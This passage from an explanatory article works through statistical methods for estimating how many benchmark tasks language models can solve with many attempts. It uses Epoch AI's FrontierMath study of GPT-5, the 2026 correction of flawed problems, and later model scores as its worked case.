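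The tester should also compare the models task by task, because only tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which has the greater reach. If the trained model solves nine tasks that the base model failed in its second test, and fails five that the base model solved in that test, the difference is four tasks, with a standard error of about the square root of 9 + 5, or 3.7. A benchmark of 100 tasks is therefore too small to show whether a difference of this size is real.

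Both models should get the same number of attempts per task and the same token limit. If training makes the answers much longer, the tester should also compare the models using the same total compute. A single temperature may suit one model better, so the tester should ideally choose the best temperature for each model on tasks outside the comparison. A claim about a training method requires several training runs, because extra attempts only reduce the uncertainty about one trained model. Someone should also read the answers to any task that only one model solved, especially if it succeeded only once or twice.

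### Tested budgets and larger ones

At budgets between 128 and 1,024 attempts, standard RLVR often leaves the fraction of tasks solved no higher than the base model's, and long training tends to lower it. RLVR may still add some tasks that the base model doesn't solve at these budgets. The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics, so it may not apply to the much larger models that AI companies train.

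A model that solves more tasks than another in 256 attempts may solve fewer in 10,000. Suppose training changes the success probabilities on 100 tasks as follows.

| Tasks | p before training | p after training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The curves then cross twice.

| Attempts per task | Tasks solved by the base model | Tasks solved by the trained model |
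|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 256 | 88 | 72 |
| 10,000 | 90 | 96 |

A tester who stopped at 256 attempts would conclude that training had reduced the model's reach, although it had made ten impossible tasks solvable. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a limit on how many times the two models' pass@k curves can cross. The limit depends on the share of each model's tasks with success probability at or below p. The curves can't cross more times than the trained model's share minus the base model's share changes sign as p increases. In the example, this difference changes sign twice, so the curves can cross at most twice. The limit is hard to use in practice because a sign change at very small p can't be detected with 256 attempts.

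If the sampling method gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability, both models can eventually produce any answer that fits within the token limit. With no limit on attempts, training therefore doesn't change which tasks they can solve. A claim that RLVR extends or shrinks what a model can solve has to specify a number of attempts.

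## A worked case: GPT-5 on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated how much of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark the models of October 2025 could solve with unlimited attempts. The study used the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the lower three of four difficulty levels. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

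Earlier results had suggested that the fraction of problems solved grows with the logarithm of the number of runs, which would mean it eventually reaches 100%. To check this, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. The model could run Python code and had ten times the usual token limit. A bug set its reasoning effort to medium instead of high. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses should be very rare.

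| Runs | Problems solved | Share of 290 | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and the study concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. If every doubling had added 5.4 points, GPT-5 would have solved every problem after about 9,000 runs.

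### The ten-problem check

GPT-5 failed 156 problems in all 32 runs. For any one of them, the zero-success bound on p is 8.9%, so we can call the problem out of reach (less than a 50% chance of at least one success) only for budgets of up to seven attempts. For the bound to hold for all 290 problems at once, it has to rise to 24%.

Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. After 132 straight failures, the bound for each problem falls to 2.2%, or 3.0% using only the 100 new attempts. Pooling the 1,000 new attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the average success probability across these ten problems.

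The study took this as evidence about the other unsolved problems too, and concluded that GPT-5 had no "gold mine" of problems it would get right with 100 more chances. But ten problems are a small sample of the 125 that no model had solved in any run. If 100 more attempts would have solved 31 of those 125, a random draw of ten would still miss all 31 about 5% of the time. The check therefore can't exclude a gold mine of about that size, which would raise GPT-5's total from 46% to 57%. If there were 15 such problems, a draw of ten would miss them all about a quarter of the time.

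The draw also left out the most promising problems for further attempts by GPT-5. Other models had solved 31 of the 156 problems that GPT-5 failed (the same number by coincidence), which shows that a model can produce the expected answers to those 31.

The author was more cautious in a note, which describes a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 has about a 0.001 probability of solving the whole problem in one attempt, so it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. The author would still call this problem "within reach", but 132 attempts at it would all fail 88% of the time. A tester would need about 3,060 failures in a row to conclude that a problem is out of reach at 709 attempts.

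### How many problems did GPT-5 solve only once?

The shrinking gains are better evidence against a gold mine, provided that the table gives averages over subsets of the 32 runs. It almost certainly does, because the last gain is 1.5%, which doesn't match a whole number of problems out of 290. Four problems would be 1.4% and five would be 1.7%.

On this reading, a random 16 of the 32 runs solve four or five fewer problems than all 32. A problem that GPT-5 solved exactly once has a 50% chance of being lost when we keep half the runs, so Q1 can't be more than twice the loss, or about nine. The estimated discovery rate, Q1/N, is therefore at most 9/32, or about 0.3 new problems per run. It is probably lower, because problems solved two or three times account for part of the loss.

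We can use this to check the gold mine. For GPT-5 to solve 31 more problems in the next 100 runs, the discovery rate would have to be at least 0.31 per run now, because the rate can only fall with more runs. We would then expect GPT-5 to have solved about ten problems exactly once, slightly more than the maximum of nine. Q1 varies by chance, so this difference isn't decisive alone. Together with the ten failed problems, it makes a gold mine of that size unlikely, but both results could easily occur if there were ten more solvable problems.

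Chao2's lower bound on the number of solvable problems needs both Q1 and Q2, and Epoch AI didn't publish either. The pairs of Q1 and Q2 values below are illustrative, but each is compatible with the loss of four or five problems.

| Q1 | Q2 | Further solvable problems (Chao2) | Bias-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 23.7 | 10.2 |

With Q1 = 6 and Q2 = 3, at least about 140 of the 290 problems (48%) are solvable. The one-sided 95% lower limit is about 135, one more than GPT-5 had already solved.

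The Chao2 estimate of 140 is a minimum, and the success counts don't give a maximum. The study's ceiling of 50%, or 145 problems, seems too low, because it would require that GPT-5 could never solve at least 20 of the 31 problems that it missed and other models solved. That may be true of a few that need a web search, which GPT-5 didn't have, but it seems unlikely for all 20.

### Two ways to extend the curve

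The study extrapolated its ceiling from the gains, each of which was about one point smaller than the last. After a gain of 1.5 points, the next would be 0.5, and the total would then level off at about 47%. The study rounded this up to 50% to allow for a longer tail of small gains, and acknowledged that the curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

If the gains stopped completely after 64 runs, GPT-5 would have hardly any problems with a small but positive probability of success. That would be odd, because hard benchmarks usually have many such problems. If the gains instead shrink by a fixed proportion, they never reach zero, but the total can still level off. The Beta model that treats some tasks as impossible behaves this way after many attempts.

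Although the choice matters little for GPT-5, it matters a lot for ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system that Epoch AI analysed. ChatGPT Agent's gains from each doubling, from 1 run up to 16, were 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Either subtracting about one point or multiplying by 0.83 at each doubling matches these gains to within 0.2 points.

| | Solved so far | Ceiling if gains shrink by a fixed amount | Ceiling if gains shrink by a fixed proportion |
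|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 32 runs | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| ChatGPT Agent, 16 runs | 49% | 55% | 69% |

The study's headline figure of 70% depends heavily on this choice. Across 127 runs of many models, 165 problems, or 57%, had been solved at least once. The author added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, then another 6 for all the other models, on the assumption that they had as much room to improve as ChatGPT Agent. Adding the gains assumes that they don't overlap, which makes the ceiling higher and so more cautious. If the gains shrink by a fixed proportion, the same sum is 57 + 4 + 20 + 20, or 101%, which sets no limit. Real gains would overlap, so this doesn't show that the models could solve everything, but it does show that 70% wasn't a cautious upper limit.

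We can also fit the whole GPT-5 curve. The table compares a single Beta distribution, chosen to match the first and last values, with a model in which half of the 290 problems are impossible and the rest follow a Beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 0.35.

| Runs | Observed | One Beta | Half impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| 2 | 101 | 97 | 101 |
| 4 | 114 | 107 | 114 |
| 8 | 123 | 117 | 123 |
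| 16 | 130 | 126 | 129 |
| 32 | 134 | 134 | 134 |

The second fit is much better, and it predicts about three new problems in the next 32 runs and about six in the next 100. This is good support for the study's claim that another hundred runs wouldn't change much. But suppose the 145 "impossible" problems each had p = 0.0001. We'd expect less than one success in total over 32 runs, so the curve would look the same. The ten-problem check would also yield no solutions 90% of the time. Yet GPT-5 would solve about 92 of the 145 in 10,000 runs, which would put it far above 50%.

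### The June 2026 correction

Some of the problems went unsolved because they contained errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. On 12 June, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295, of which ten are public. The 2025 study had allowed for errors in 10% of problems.

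Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced the new version, calls the errors "small but critical". Models ranked in a similar order on the corrected problems but all scored higher. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, solved 87% of Tiers 1–3. Before the correction, GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record of 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Result on Tiers 1–3 | Version | Solved |
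|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, average of single runs | Original | 29% |
| GPT-5, 32 runs | Original | 46% |
| Any model, 127 runs | Original | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% |

The 2025 study suggested tracking whether later gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would show better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% is about 145 problems, which could in principle all be among the 165 that some model had solved by October 2025. Claude Fable 5's 87% is about 248 of the 285 private problems, so it must have solved at least 80 that no model had solved by then.

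### Why the ceiling failed

A score of 87% is well above both ceilings. But three things changed between the two measurements, and their effects are hard to separate, so the score doesn't mean GPT-5 could have solved more than half of the original problems.

A wrong answer key can make a problem look impossible, just as a faulty unit test can. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one public problem contained a misprint, and that several models had answered the misprinted version correctly without getting credit. If the 125 problems that no model had solved had errors at the average rate, about 53 of them were faulty. The real number is probably higher, because a problem with a wrong answer key is much more likely to go unsolved. Some of the apparent limit on the models therefore came from errors in the problems or their answer keys, which no analysis of the success counts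 could have revealed.

A ceiling of this kind can be correct for the original benchmark but misleading about the model's mathematical ability. Comparing GPT-5's scores on the original and corrected versions, with the same settings, would show how much the errors affected them. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of Claude Fable 5's 80 or more new problems earlier models had already answered correctly.

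ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the 2025 study with a web search tool, and it solved 14 problems that no other system did. The study's counts also imply that ChatGPT Agent solved 18 problems that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs. Models can't simply look up solutions to FrontierMath problems, but some problems require adapting obscure results. A search can also provide a shortcut. Epoch AI reports that on one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

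The June 2026 scores also used maximum reasoning effort, while the GPT-5 runs used medium, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI thought high effort might raise GPT-5's ceiling by a few points. On the usual scaffold, with the smaller token limit, GPT-5 scored 27% at high effort and 25% at medium, so effort alone probably explains little of the jump to 87%.

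**New models.** The 70% ceiling applied to the models available in October 2025. A new model has its own success probability on each problem, so its score can't show that the old estimate was wrong. The study forecast that better models would soon pass 70%, and cited a projection that this would happen in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% in June, although on corrected problems.

Training on the test problems could also make a new model look better. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to all 290 original problems and the solutions to 237 of them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those 237 and 42% of the other 53. Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant, but with only 53 problems in the second group, a moderate advantage from having the solutions would be hard to detect. Training on the problems wouldn't explain Claude Fable 5's score, because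 Anthropic made that model and only OpenAI has this access.

Tier 4 shows how quickly new models can exceed what seemed to be a limit for all models. After a test of GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that models had collectively solved 17 of the 48 problems. The total rose to 20 after GPT-5.4. Epoch AI then corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. Later that month, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), reported that Astra had solved the last one.
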